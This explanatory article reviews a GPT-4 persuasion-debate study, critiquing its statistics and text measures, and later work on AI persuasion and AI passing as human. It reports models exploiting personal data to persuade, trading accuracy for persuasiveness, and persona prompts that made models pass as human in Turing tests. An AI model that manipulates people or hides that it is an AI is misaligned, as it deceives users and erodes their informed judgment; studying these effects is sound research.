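# How GPT-4 and human debaters argued differently in Francesco Salvi's persuasion experiment

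## What was the experiment, and how were arguments and opinions measured?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. Models of this kind write fluently and at almost no cost, so researchers soon asked whether they could change people's opinions, and whether knowing something about the person would help. In many early studies, people read a finished message. Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West instead set up live written debates, in which some participants argued with another person and some with GPT-4. They published the study as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025.

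Salvi and his colleagues' best-known result is that GPT-4, when given a few personal facts about its opponent, moved opinions more than human debaters did. They also compared what people and GPT-4 wrote, and asked participants afterwards whether they thought they had debated a human or an AI. These secondary analyses may help explain why GPT-4 was persuasive, but their reliability depends a good deal on the experiment's design and measures.

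Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues released a preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, in March 2024, when they had 820 participants and were still collecting 40 of the planned debates. The journal article includes all 900 participants, and its figures supersede the preprint's. The preprint is still useful because it prints the topics, GPT-4's prompts and the regression formula in full.

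### The debates

The researchers recruited 900 adults in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person could join only one debate.

The topics were 30 questions about American politics and society. The researchers had 60 US residents rate 60 candidate questions, then dropped the 10 on which the raters agreed most and the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of ten by "strength", the average distance of the raters' answers from neutral. The sorting is rough. The low-strength group includes whether abortion should be legal, while the high-strength group includes whether students should wear school uniforms. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues found that the groups matched the participants' own strength of opinion very poorly.

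The experiment randomly determined whether a participant debated a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent received personal data about the participant, and which of three strength groups the topic came from. Each of the twelve combinations had 50 debates, for a total of 600. In the personalised condition, the opponent, human or GPT-4, saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The experiment also randomly assigned who argued for the proposition (PRO) and who argued against it (CON), regardless of what participants believed.

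| Opponent | Opponent has personal data | Debates | Participants | Participants in the analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human | Yes | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | No | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | | 600 | 900 | 750 |

The analyses therefore cover 750 people, 450 who faced a human and 300 who faced GPT-4. They leave out the opinions of the 150 people who saw their opponent's data in personalised debates between humans, because these debaters have no counterpart on the GPT-4 side. Only one person in each of those debates saw the other's data, and the researchers wanted to know how far the other person moved, since that person was in the same position as someone in a personalised debate with GPT-4.

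A session began with the survey that collected the personal data. Every five minutes the platform matched the people who had finished it with opponents, and the pair then went through four timed stages:

- Screening (1 minute): the participant rated agreement with the proposition from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree", without yet knowing which side to argue. A second question asked how much the participant had thought about the topic before.
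- Opening (4 minutes): each side wrote its main arguments.
- Rebuttal (3 minutes): each side answered the other's opening.
- Conclusion (3 minutes): each side answered the rebuttal or restated its case.

GPT-4 wrote in the same three stages as the human debaters, and its prompts limited it to one or two sentences in each. In an exit survey, participants answered the agreement question again, along with a question about their opponent's identity, which the researchers then revealed.

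The rules forbade participants from using AI tools. The researchers read every debate and discarded 20 in which a human showed clear signs of AI use or plagiarism, along with 13 that contained empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, then ran new debates to replace them. One of the signs they looked for was ChatGPT's characteristic style, so the check removed some of the human texts that most resembled GPT-4's and may have made the two kinds of writing look slightly more different than they were.

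### From two answers to one measure of persuasion

A participant's raw answers do not show who persuaded whom, because agreeing more with a proposition is a win for the opponent only if the opponent was arguing for it. Salvi and colleagues therefore recoded every answer as agreement with the opponent's side. If *A* is the answer on the 1 to 5 scale, the recoded value is

- 6 − *A* for a participant who argued PRO, and
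- *A* for a participant who argued CON.

A participant assigned to argue for school uniforms might answer 4 before the debate and 3 after it. Her opponent argued against uniforms, so her agreement with the opponent's side rises from 6 − 4 = 2 to 6 − 3 = 3, an opinion change of +1. If she had argued against uniforms and given the same answers, they would have stayed as 4 and 3, for an opinion change of −1. The recoding assumes that the scale is symmetrical, so that a 4 for a proposition is equivalent to a 2 for its opposite.

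The average opinion change was below zero in every condition except debates with personalised GPT-4, meaning that people tended to finish closer to the side they had been told to argue. In the preprint, which used a smaller sample, the average was −0.22 points in ordinary debates between humans and +0.14 in debates with personalised GPT-4. A simple linear regression in the journal article puts the gap between these two conditions at 0.36 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60). Much of GPT-4's advantage over human debaters therefore came from avoiding a negative change. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues suspected that the format contributed to the negative averages, because participants wrote their own arguments before reading anyone else's and may have persuaded themselves.

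### The main result

The researchers' preferred analysis, a partial proportional odds model, compares the odds of ending the debate above a given cut on the recoded scale, without treating the five answers as evenly spaced numbers. For a cut between 3 and 4, the odds are the share of participants who end at 4 or 5 divided by the share who end at 1, 2 or 3. The model adjusts for each participant's agreement before the debate. For each condition, it estimates a single factor, the same at every cut, by which the odds differ from those in ordinary debates between humans. The researchers report this factor as a relative change in odds, so 1.812 becomes +81.2%.

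The change was +81.2% for personalised GPT-4 (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%), +21.9% for GPT-4 without personal data (*P* = 0.30), and −15.7% for humans with personal data (*P* = 0.38). Neither of the last two differs reliably from the reference group, but the intervals are wide. The interval for GPT-4 without personal data runs from −16.2% to +77.3%, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as that of personalised GPT-4.

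A change in odds is easy to misread as a change in the number of people persuaded. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of participants in the reference group end above a given threshold. Their odds of doing so are 40 to 60, or 0.667. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 1.208, or about 55% of participants. The odds rise by 81%, while the share of participants rises by about 15 percentage points.

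The other figure in Salvi and colleagues' abstract, 64.4%, is the same result expressed as a probability, which is the odds divided by the odds plus one (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). Salvi and colleagues interpret it as how often a personalised GPT-4 debater is more persuasive than a human one, leaving aside cases in which the two are equally persuasive. If there were no difference between them, the figure would be 50%. Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are* mistakenly reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive".

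The original article also reported that personalised GPT-4 beat GPT-4 without personal data (*P* = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced this result to a calculation error. The correct estimate is +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and *P* = 0.07. The advantage of personalised GPT-4 over human debaters still holds, but the experiment does not establish that the personal data produced it.

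### How the researchers measured the writing

Most of the text measures come from LIWC-22 (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that looks up each word of a text in a dictionary of categories. The researchers ran it on the combined text of everything a debater wrote in the three stages. For an ordinary category, the program gives the percentage of words that belong to it, so if 3 words in 60 are "I", "me" or "my", first-person singular pronouns score 5%. The researchers used the counts for pronouns and for positive and negative emotion words, and the total number of words.

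LIWC-22 also computes four summary scores, each a weighted mixture of categories that the program converts to a percentile from 1 to 99. Clout stands for confident, high-status language, Authentic for spontaneous and unguarded language, and Tone for the balance of positive over negative emotion. The fourth, the Analytic score, matters most for the comparison with GPT-4, and its name promises more than it delivers. According to the documentation of LIWC, it began as an index that Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, derived from more than 50,000 college admissions essays. Their simple version of the index is

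30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations,

where each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. The exact algorithm in LIWC-22 is proprietary, but the documentation refers users to the published research for the calculation.

The formula for the Analytic score subtracts pronouns. In a 50-word text each word counts for 2%, so replacing one "the" with "you" takes off 2 points for the lost article and 2 more for the added pronoun. If one group of debaters uses fewer pronouns than another and also has a higher Analytic score, the two findings are not independent, because the first partly produces the second. Negations also lower the score, which is awkward in a debate, where half the participants have to argue that something should not happen.

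The formula also doesn't measure whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Pennebaker and colleagues found that essays high on the index described objects and plans in relatively formal, precise language, while essays low on it tended to tell personal stories. Students with higher scores later got somewhat better grades (correlations of about 0.2). Other researchers have used the index as a proxy for deliberate, rational thought, and *Analytic thinking as revealed by function words* (Markowitz, 2023) examined what it actually measures. It is safest to treat the debates' Analytic scores as a measure of formal style.

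Readability has a simpler measure. Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease formula in 1948:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Higher scores mean easier text. The sentence "School uniforms cost less than most parents expect" has 8 words and 12 syllables, or 1.5 syllables per word, and scores 206.835 − 8.12 − 126.9 = 71.8. Replacing "expect" with "anticipate" raises the syllable count to 14 and lowers the score by 21 points, to 50.7, although the new sentence isn't much harder to follow.

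That sensitivity is a problem for all these measures when the texts are short. GPT-4's prompts asked for only three to six sentences over a whole debate, and LIWC's developers caution that the summary scores are unreliable without enough text. A single debater's score is therefore not very informative, though averaging over 150 debates removes much of the noise.

The researchers analyzed the social side of the arguments using ten "social dimensions": knowledge, power, status, trust, support, romance, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. The scheme comes from a review of sociology and social psychology, and *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (Choi, Aiello and colleagues, 2020) showed that software can detect all ten in written conversation. Knowledge means the exchange of ideas or information. *P1SCO* (2026), which had people label texts with the same scheme, defines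 similarity as shared interests, motivations or outlooks, support as emotional or practical aid and companionship, and trust as a willingness to rely on another's actions or judgments.

The software has ten separate classifiers, one for each dimension, so a sentence can score high on several at once. *Multidimensional Tie Strength and Economic Development* (2022) reports an average area under the curve of 0.84, which means that, on average, a classifier scores a text that expresses its dimension higher than one that does not about 84% of the time. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues averaged the scores over the sentences of the opening stage only, which for GPT-4 means one or two sentences per debate.

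The journal article adds a coding of persuasive strategies, among them storytelling, and sets out the procedure in its supplementary information.

### What the researchers planned in advance

Salvi and colleagues publicly registered their plan on 18 December 2023. It included nine conditions and listed the personalised debates between humans as an optional extra, which they later ran in full. The original nine-condition analysis gave consistent results. It is less clear whether the plan also covered the text measures and the question about the opponent's identity. The article describes the whole study as preregistered, but it describes only the parts of the plan that concern the conditions and the exclusion of debates, and Salvi and colleagues call the comparison of textual features descriptive. Without evidence that they planned these analyses beforehand, it is better to treat them as exploratory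 and to give a *P* value just under 0.05 less weight than in a planned test.

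## How did GPT-4's arguments differ from human ones, and does that explain its persuasiveness?

GPT-4's arguments were short, formal and factual. The human debaters wrote more, used plainer language, and referred to themselves and their opponents more often. The table lists the differences Salvi and colleagues found and whether GPT-4's prompts might have contributed to them.

| Feature | Higher for | Did the prompts contribute? |
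|---|---|---|
| Analytic score | GPT-4 | Probably, indirectly |
| Factual knowledge, logical reasoning | GPT-4 | No clear sign of it |
| "I", "me", "my" | Humans | Not directly |
| "You", "your" | Humans | Yes |
| Length | Humans | Yes |
| Reading ease | Humans | Probably |
| Similarity, support, trust | Humans | Possibly |
| Storytelling | Humans | Probably |

Salvi and colleagues say the prompts partly explain only two of the differences, length and the use of "you". The other entries in the last column are inferences from the prompts' wording.

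The article plots the distribution of each LIWC-22 measure and of reading ease without giving averages in the main text, so the direction of each difference is clear but not its size. The plots also cover emotion words, Clout, Authentic and Tone, but the text doesn't mention a difference between humans and GPT-4 on any of them. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues add that the humans' openings contained more elements of fun. They also recalculated the social dimensions with a correction for length, which matters because GPT-4 wrote so little, and the results hardly changed.

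The rows of the table aren't independent findings. Take two invented arguments against school uniforms, each 14 words long:

- "I hated my uniform, and my parents hated it because they paid for it."
- "The cost of a uniform places an unfair burden on families with low incomes."

The first sentence scores −20 on the simple version of the Analytic index because its six pronouns and two conjunctions all lower its score. The second scores about 73 because it has three articles and three prepositions, which raise the score, and nothing that lowers it. The first is also easier to read, with a Flesch score of 72 against 60. Yet both sentences make much the same point about cost, and neither supports it better. A debater who argues from personal experience changes four rows of the table at once: storytelling, "I", reading ease and the Analytic score.

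### What the prompts required

The opening prompt told GPT-4 to pretend it was in an online debate and to argue for its assigned side. It gave GPT-4 "a very limited space (1-2 sentences)" and told it to get straight to the point. It also told GPT-4 to leave out greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen" and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The rebuttal and conclusion prompts supplied the opponent's latest text and repeated the length limit, but not the rule about direct address. Human debaters had a time limit but no sentence limit.

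The difference in length follows almost directly from this. The rule about direct address would also have removed many uses of "you", which would have raised the Analytic score.

The prompts may also have made GPT-4 harder to read by limiting the number of sentences but not the number of words, which encourages long sentences. Joining two 15-word sentences into one of 30 words lowers the Flesch score by about 15 points, even if the words stay the same. According to the preprint's review of earlier studies, readers generally rated persuasive texts by GPT-3, an earlier model, as easier to read than human ones, so difficult prose is not a fixed trait of AI writing.

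One or two sentences also leave little room for a story. But the prompts didn't forbid "I", and GPT-4 could have invented a personal experience, such as wearing a school uniform as a child. The prompts didn't ask for facts or evidence either, so of all the differences, they explain GPT-4's heavier use of factual content least well, although the demand for brevity may have left less room for friendlier material. All of these results describe GPT-4 under one set of prompts, and Salvi and colleagues stress that prompting strongly influences how a model writes.

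### Did GPT-4 reason better?

The article describes GPT-4 as using "logical and analytical thinking substantially more than humans", but this doesn't show that its reasoning was better. Neither the Analytic score nor the knowledge classifier measures whether an argument is sound, and a debater can rely heavily on logical reasoning and still reason badly.

*Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) looked at reasoning more directly, though in a different task. American college debaters prepare "evidence cards", which are excerpts from a published source with the key passages marked for reading aloud and a short summary, called a tag, at the top. The researchers took 30 cards that students had made for a single debate topic and had a GPT model select key points and write tags for the same source texts. (The researchers variously call the model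 GPT-4, ChatGPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o.) They rated the cards for credibility, emotional appeal and logic, and recorded the kinds of argument each contained.

The model's cards relied on established facts more often than the students' did (47% against 20%) but used cause-and-effect reasoning less often (37% against 97%). The students also scored significantly higher on overall logic, but the two groups did not differ significantly on credibility or emotional appeal.

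With only 30 cards on each side, chance could explain the gap in facts (14 of the model's cards against 6 of the students') much more easily than the gap in cause-and-effect reasoning (11 against 29). Length may explain part of the reasoning gap, since a chain of causes takes space and the passages marked for reading aloud averaged 24 words for the model and 67 for the students. The task was also very different from Salvi and colleagues' debates. The model picked passages from a text and never faced an opponent, and the students were practised debaters, whereas Salvi and colleagues recruited members of the public who had a few minutes to write. Wu and colleagues' results therefore cannot settle who reasoned better in those debates. But they do show that an argument can contain more facts and still have weaker reasoning, so GPT-4's factual, formal style is poor evidence that it argued more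 logically.

### Style or choice of arguments?

Salvi and colleagues found that the distributions of text features were very similar whether or not GPT-4 had personal data, yet only personalised GPT-4 clearly beat human debaters. If style fully explained GPT-4's success, it should have worked about equally well in both conditions, so by this reasoning something other than style must have made the difference.

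Salvi told the psychology news site PsyPost that GPT-4's advantage came "from what it chose to argue" (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*). He said that in debates on universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen, for example, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a way to promote economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Two such arguments could easily have the same number of pronouns, sentence length and Analytic score.

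The prompt for the personalised condition instructed GPT-4 to use the opponent's personal data "astutely" to find arguments more likely to persuade them. It marked political orientation as "important!" and prohibited any explicit mention of the opponent's characteristics. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the personal data would affect which points it raised but leave few traces in its wording.

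This account is plausible, but Salvi and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and call the underlying process "a very open question". They support it with examples of debates. To test it properly, researchers would need to count the issues that GPT-4 raised with different kinds of people and check whether matched arguments persuaded better than mismatched ones. The text measures are also too coarse to establish that the two versions of GPT-4 wrote identically. For example, they would miss a difference in how respectfully GPT-4 treated an opposing view unless it changed the words that the software counts.

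A bigger difficulty is that the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 may not be real. The article treated it as an established result in need of an explanation, but after the correction it is no longer statistically significant. The estimates can be split as follows:

1.812 = 1.219 × 1.487

Personalised GPT-4's advantage over human debaters is the product of two factors. The first, 1.219, is the advantage of GPT-4 without personal data, which includes any effect of its style. The second, 1.487, is what the personal data added. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, personal data account for two thirds of the advantage and everything else about GPT-4 for one third.

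Both shares are very imprecise. The intervals around both factors are wide enough that GPT-4's general ability could account for nearly the whole advantage, and personal data for none of it. The experiment is therefore compatible with an important effect of style. In the correction, Salvi and colleagues advise caution about crediting the result to personalisation alone, rather than to GPT-4's general ability to persuade.

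The human debaters may also have been weak opponents for reasons that have little to do with style. Many had to defend a position they didn't hold, and might have done so half-heartedly. Salvi and colleagues checked this by adding the opponent's own opinion to their statistical model, where it had no significant effect (*P* = 0.22). They also repeated the analysis using only opponents who argued for a side they already agreed with, and personalised GPT-4 was still more persuasive than humans (+122.8%, 95% interval 6.2% to 367.3%). Because the interval is so wide, this result is only modest evidence against the half-heartedness explanation.

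Time pressure is harder to rule out. Humans who received personal data had to read it and work out how to use it within the same few minutes. Salvi told Dolan that most people don't know how to tailor an argument on the fly. He may be right, but the participants had little chance to try.

### Later tests of style

Salvi was also a lead author on *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment that examined particular features of AI writing. In it, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the human or AI persuader had to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding,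 which makes them a tougher comparison than unpaid ones.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans. Claude averaged 70 words per chat, against 14 for humans, even though its prompt asked for very concise messages. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the AI used fewer words than humans but was still more persuasive, at least when it had personal data. Length alone therefore can't explain both results. Reading difficulty is a better candidate, since the AI's text was harder to read in both experiments. In the quiz, a standard formula put Claude's messages at an eighth-grade reading level and the humans' at a third- or fourth-grade level. Liu and colleagues suggest that complex language may signal expertise, but they didn't test whether it accounted for Claude's advantage.

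They did test five other features with a mediation analysis, which tries to work out how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It estimates how much more Claude used a feature than humans did, then how strongly that feature went together with compliance, and multiplies the two. The features were:

- total number of words
- positive or negative sentiment
- hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably"
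- boosters, such as "deeply"
- maximizers, which express complete certainty or the extreme end of a scale, such as "completely" and "totally".

When the researchers analysed all five features together, only maximizers clearly helped explain the difference in compliance between Claude and human persuaders. Claude used more of them, and people complied more with persuaders who used more of them. Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7) of the 7.9-point difference, or a little under a fifth. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval (−1.4 to 10.9) includes zero. Claude also hedged less than humans did, but the researchers found no link between hedging and compliance.

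So extreme certainty may have helped Claude, though the evidence is fairly weak. The analysis was exploratory, and although the researchers randomly assigned people to Claude or a human, they didn't randomly vary the wording. Liu and colleagues point out that maximizers may reflect some other feature of AI writing that they didn't measure. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gives another reason for doubt. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, and their use was again associated with compliance, yet overall DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment.

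### Later tests of facts and personal data

Much stronger evidence comes from experiments that tell a model how to argue and measure the result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Unlike in Salvi and colleagues' debates, they didn't have to defend an assigned side.

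The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The basic one asked them to be as persuasive as possible, and others asked for a particular strategy, such as storytelling or appeals to the person's moral values. The most successful prompt told the models to provide facts and evidence. Models given that prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Some of the other strategies did worse than the basic prompt.

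Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Strategies that produced more of these claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of opinion change. The correlation was high (0.76), but its interval was wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so the claims didn't have to be true to persuade.

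This makes GPT-4's reliance on facts a more credible part of the explanation than its formal tone. But the comparison is limited because one version of GPT-4o, given the information prompt, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, while GPT-4's short texts had room for only a few.

Personal data had a much smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it. In the first, they put each participant's initial opinion and explanation of it in the prompt. In the second, they trained models on personal data, and in the third, they trained a second model to select the best reply for each person. On average across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. That is small next to the 8 to 10 points that a conversation produced anyway, and it counts against the idea that matching arguments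 to people was the main source of GPT-4's advantage.

The British experiments don't rule the idea out for Salvi and colleagues' debates. Participants in those experiments could say what they really thought, so even a model without personal data could adapt to them during the conversation. In the debates, people argued for a randomly assigned side, and their messages revealed much less about their actual views. Six facts about a person might be more useful in that setting.

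The advantage of facts also varies between models. Two survey experiments from 2026, with 19,145 participants, compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Prompts that called for information made Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but made OpenAI's GPT substantially less so. A general finding about what makes language models persuasive may therefore not hold for GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues propose testing GPT-4 itself by keeping the debate format and prompting the model to rely less on logic and appeal more to support and trust, as the human debaters did.

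## Could participants tell that they were debating an AI?

Participants could choose only "human" or "AI" when asked about their opponent in the exit survey. Salvi and colleagues had told them that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible, not to work out what they were debating. This was meant to keep them from treating the debate as a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But the instruction also revealed that the opponent might be an AI, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone arguing with a stranger online.

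Of the participants who faced GPT-4, 75% said their opponent was an AI. Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's writing style had "distinctive features that are easy to spot". Of those who faced a human, 52.0% said their opponent was human (95% interval 47.3% to 56.7%), which is not significantly different from chance (*P* = 0.42). Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to identify human opponents. Their correction of September 2026 leaves both figures unchanged.

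### What the two rates mean together

These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If GPT-4's style had been easy to spot, people who debated a human should have been able to tell from its absence, yet almost half of them answered "AI".

The 75% can't show by itself that participants recognised anything. People who answered "AI" at random three times out of four, whoever their opponent was, would also be right in 75% of debates with GPT-4. They would be right in only 25% of debates with humans. By the same reasoning, the 52% doesn't show that participants were guessing, because guessers would have answered "AI" equally often to both kinds of opponent. The two rates have to be read together. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of people in each group gives these approximate counts:

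| Answer | Faced GPT-4 | Faced a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 225 | 216 | 441 |
| "Human" | 75 | 234 | 309 |
| Total | 300 | 450 | 750 |

Participants said they had debated an AI 75% of the time when their opponent was an AI and 48% of the time when their opponent was human, a gap of 27 percentage points. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is about 20 to 34 points, so participants clearly distinguished AI from human opponents better than chance.

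But participants also suspected AI too often. About 441 people thought they had faced one and only 300 had, so just 51% of the "AI" answers were right, compared with 76% of the "human" answers. Part of this gap arose because 60% of the people in the analysis faced a human, which made a "human" answer more likely to be right. With equal numbers of AI and human opponents, the same participants would have been right in 61% of their "AI" answers and 68% of their "human" answers.

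Participants' success rates at recognizing AI and human opponents average 63.5%, regardless of the mix of opponents. Guessing would give 50% and perfect recognition 100%, so their ability was real but too modest to call GPT-4 "easy to spot". The rates also don't establish that style gave GPT-4 away, since participants gave no reasons for their answers.

### Which texts did people take for AI?

Salvi and colleagues looked for the cues indirectly, by checking which features of the opponent's text went together with the answer "AI". In the journal article, they report that participants associated easy-to-read texts with human opponents (*P* = 0.04). The preprint has the full analysis on the smaller sample. It is a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of answering "AI" change with one feature while every other feature in the model stays the same. It includes eleven text measures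 and the debate condition. These are the results for the measures on which GPT-4 and the human debaters differed:

| Feature of the opponent's text | Coefficient | 95% interval | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | −1.16 | −2.34 to 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "I", "me", "my" | −0.15 | −0.31 to 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Length (logarithm of word count) | 0.31 | −0.17 to 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Analytic score | 0.30 | −0.61 to 1.21 | 0.52 |
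| "You", "your" | 0.06 | −0.18 to 0.29 | 0.63 |

A negative coefficient means that people who read texts with more of the feature were less likely to answer "AI". The researchers divided the reading-ease score by 100, so a score 20 points higher corresponds to about 21% lower odds of an "AI" answer.

The results for readability and first-person pronouns are borderline and provide only weak evidence. If none of the eleven measures mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one *P* value fell below 0.05. The directions of the two results are at least sensible, because GPT-4 did write texts that were harder to read and used "I" less. Anyone who relied on these cues would have been right more often than wrong.

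Formality may well have influenced participants' guesses, even though the Analytic score had no clear association with "AI" answers (*P* = 0.52). GPT-4 scored much higher on this measure than humans did, so one would expect formal texts to attract "AI" answers. But the coefficient compares texts that differ in Analytic score while having the same pronoun use, length, readability and kind of opponent. Such texts are scarce because these features tend to change together, so the estimate is very imprecise. Its interval includes effects ranging from cutting the odds of an "AI" answer by almost half to more than tripling them as the Analytic score goes from its lowest possible value to its highest.

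The debate condition causes a similar problem, since any cue that separates GPT-4 from humans is also correlated with the variable for who the opponent was. In the raw rates, the odds of an "AI" answer were 3.25 times as high for GPT-4 as for humans. In the preprint's regression, which holds the text features constant, they were only 1.84 times as high for GPT-4 without personal data and 1.58 times as high for personalised GPT-4, and neither figure differs reliably from 1. We would expect a drop like this if participants relied on the features that the software measures, but the intervals are too wide to support a stronger conclusion, and the two calculations use slightly different samples. Testing all the text features together would be more informative than reading eleven coefficients one by one. Other researchers could do this, since Salvi and colleagues have released the debates.

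### How far the rates can be trusted

Participants chose between two answers and did not rate their confidence, so the data don't distinguish those who were certain from those who had no idea. Some of the 216 people who mistook a human for an AI may have had only a faint suspicion.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports a later experiment that gave people more ways to answer. In it, 786 people worked in groups of three through live text chat, then judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or answered "not sure". They answered "AI" for 32% of the AI teammates (217 of 685) and 28% of the human ones (245 of 887). That gap of 4 percentage points compares with 27 in the debates. Participants also rated how human each teammate seemed, and the AI teammates scored slightly but significantly lower, averaging 5.10 against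 5.40. A rating scale can evidently detect an impression that hardly affects a choice between categories. Salvi and colleagues' question did not include such a scale.

Some participants who were marked wrong for answering "AI" about a human opponent may have been reading chatbot text that the opponent had pasted in, since the researchers' check for AI use could only catch obvious cases. The check also removed human texts that resembled GPT-4's, which would make participants look better at telling the two apart, but this effect is probably small because only 20 debates were discarded and 600 were kept.

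The biggest limitation of the 75% figure is that it comes from one model under one set of instructions. Salvi and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They told it to be brief, but didn't tell it to sound like an ordinary person or hide that it was an AI.

### Newer models in live conversation

Instructions of that kind make a large difference. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 people (126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific) take turns as judges and as human witnesses. Each judge chatted on a split screen with two witnesses at once, one human and one AI. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human, how confident they were and why.

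The researchers tested two recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. A later 15-minute version of the experiment had 205 new participants and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model.

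| AI witness | Prompt | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | not tested |

Since one of the two witnesses was always human, judges who couldn't tell them apart would pick the AI as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt much more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the actual people did. When the same model had the minimal prompt, judges usually picked the real person instead. How recognisable an AI is therefore depends heavily on its prompt, so a single figure for "GPT-4" or "GPT-4.5" means little unless the prompt is also given.

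An earlier experiment that Jones and Bergen describe is closer to the debates, because it used GPT-4 and each judge spoke to only one witness. With a persona prompt, GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, compared with 25% in Salvi and colleagues' debates. The formats also differ, since casual chat leaves room for small talk and a timed debate does not. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-4 could have been much harder to identify in the debates if the researchers had wanted it to be.

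Jones and Bergen's judges had an easier task than the debaters in some respects, because they were trying to find the AI, could ask whatever they liked, and had a real person for comparison. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, people with the debaters' success rates of 75% and 52% would pick the right witness about 70% of the time if they saw both side by side. The judges from Prolific, where Salvi and colleagues also recruited, were right 58% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt. They played only 76 games, so the gap could be partly chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the results with the persona prompt.

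Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. When the judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a "human" turn of phrase.

Style can mislead people who are trying to identify an AI, as a Turing test in Finland shows. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 16 participants gave colloquial language as a reason for their judgment, in a total of 23 exchanges. They always took it as a sign of a human, but in most of those exchanges the AI had written it. Participants in the debates seem to have used a similar rule when they judged easy-to-read texts to be human. The rule worked to the extent it did because GPT-4 happened to write formally, and a prompt that asked for plain, chatty arguments could have made the rule misleading.

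Even a model that fools people may leave traces in its text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested detection software on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right on 68.5% of these pairs when the AI had no persona and 39.9% when it had one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right on 89% of all the pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that judged the conversations by reading them, was as vulnerable to the persona as people were, with its accuracy falling from 95.8% to 59.0%. A program that counts patterns can thus detect AI text that still looks human to a reader. The differences that LIWC-22 found between GPT-4's arguments and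 human ones therefore don't show how many participants noticed them.

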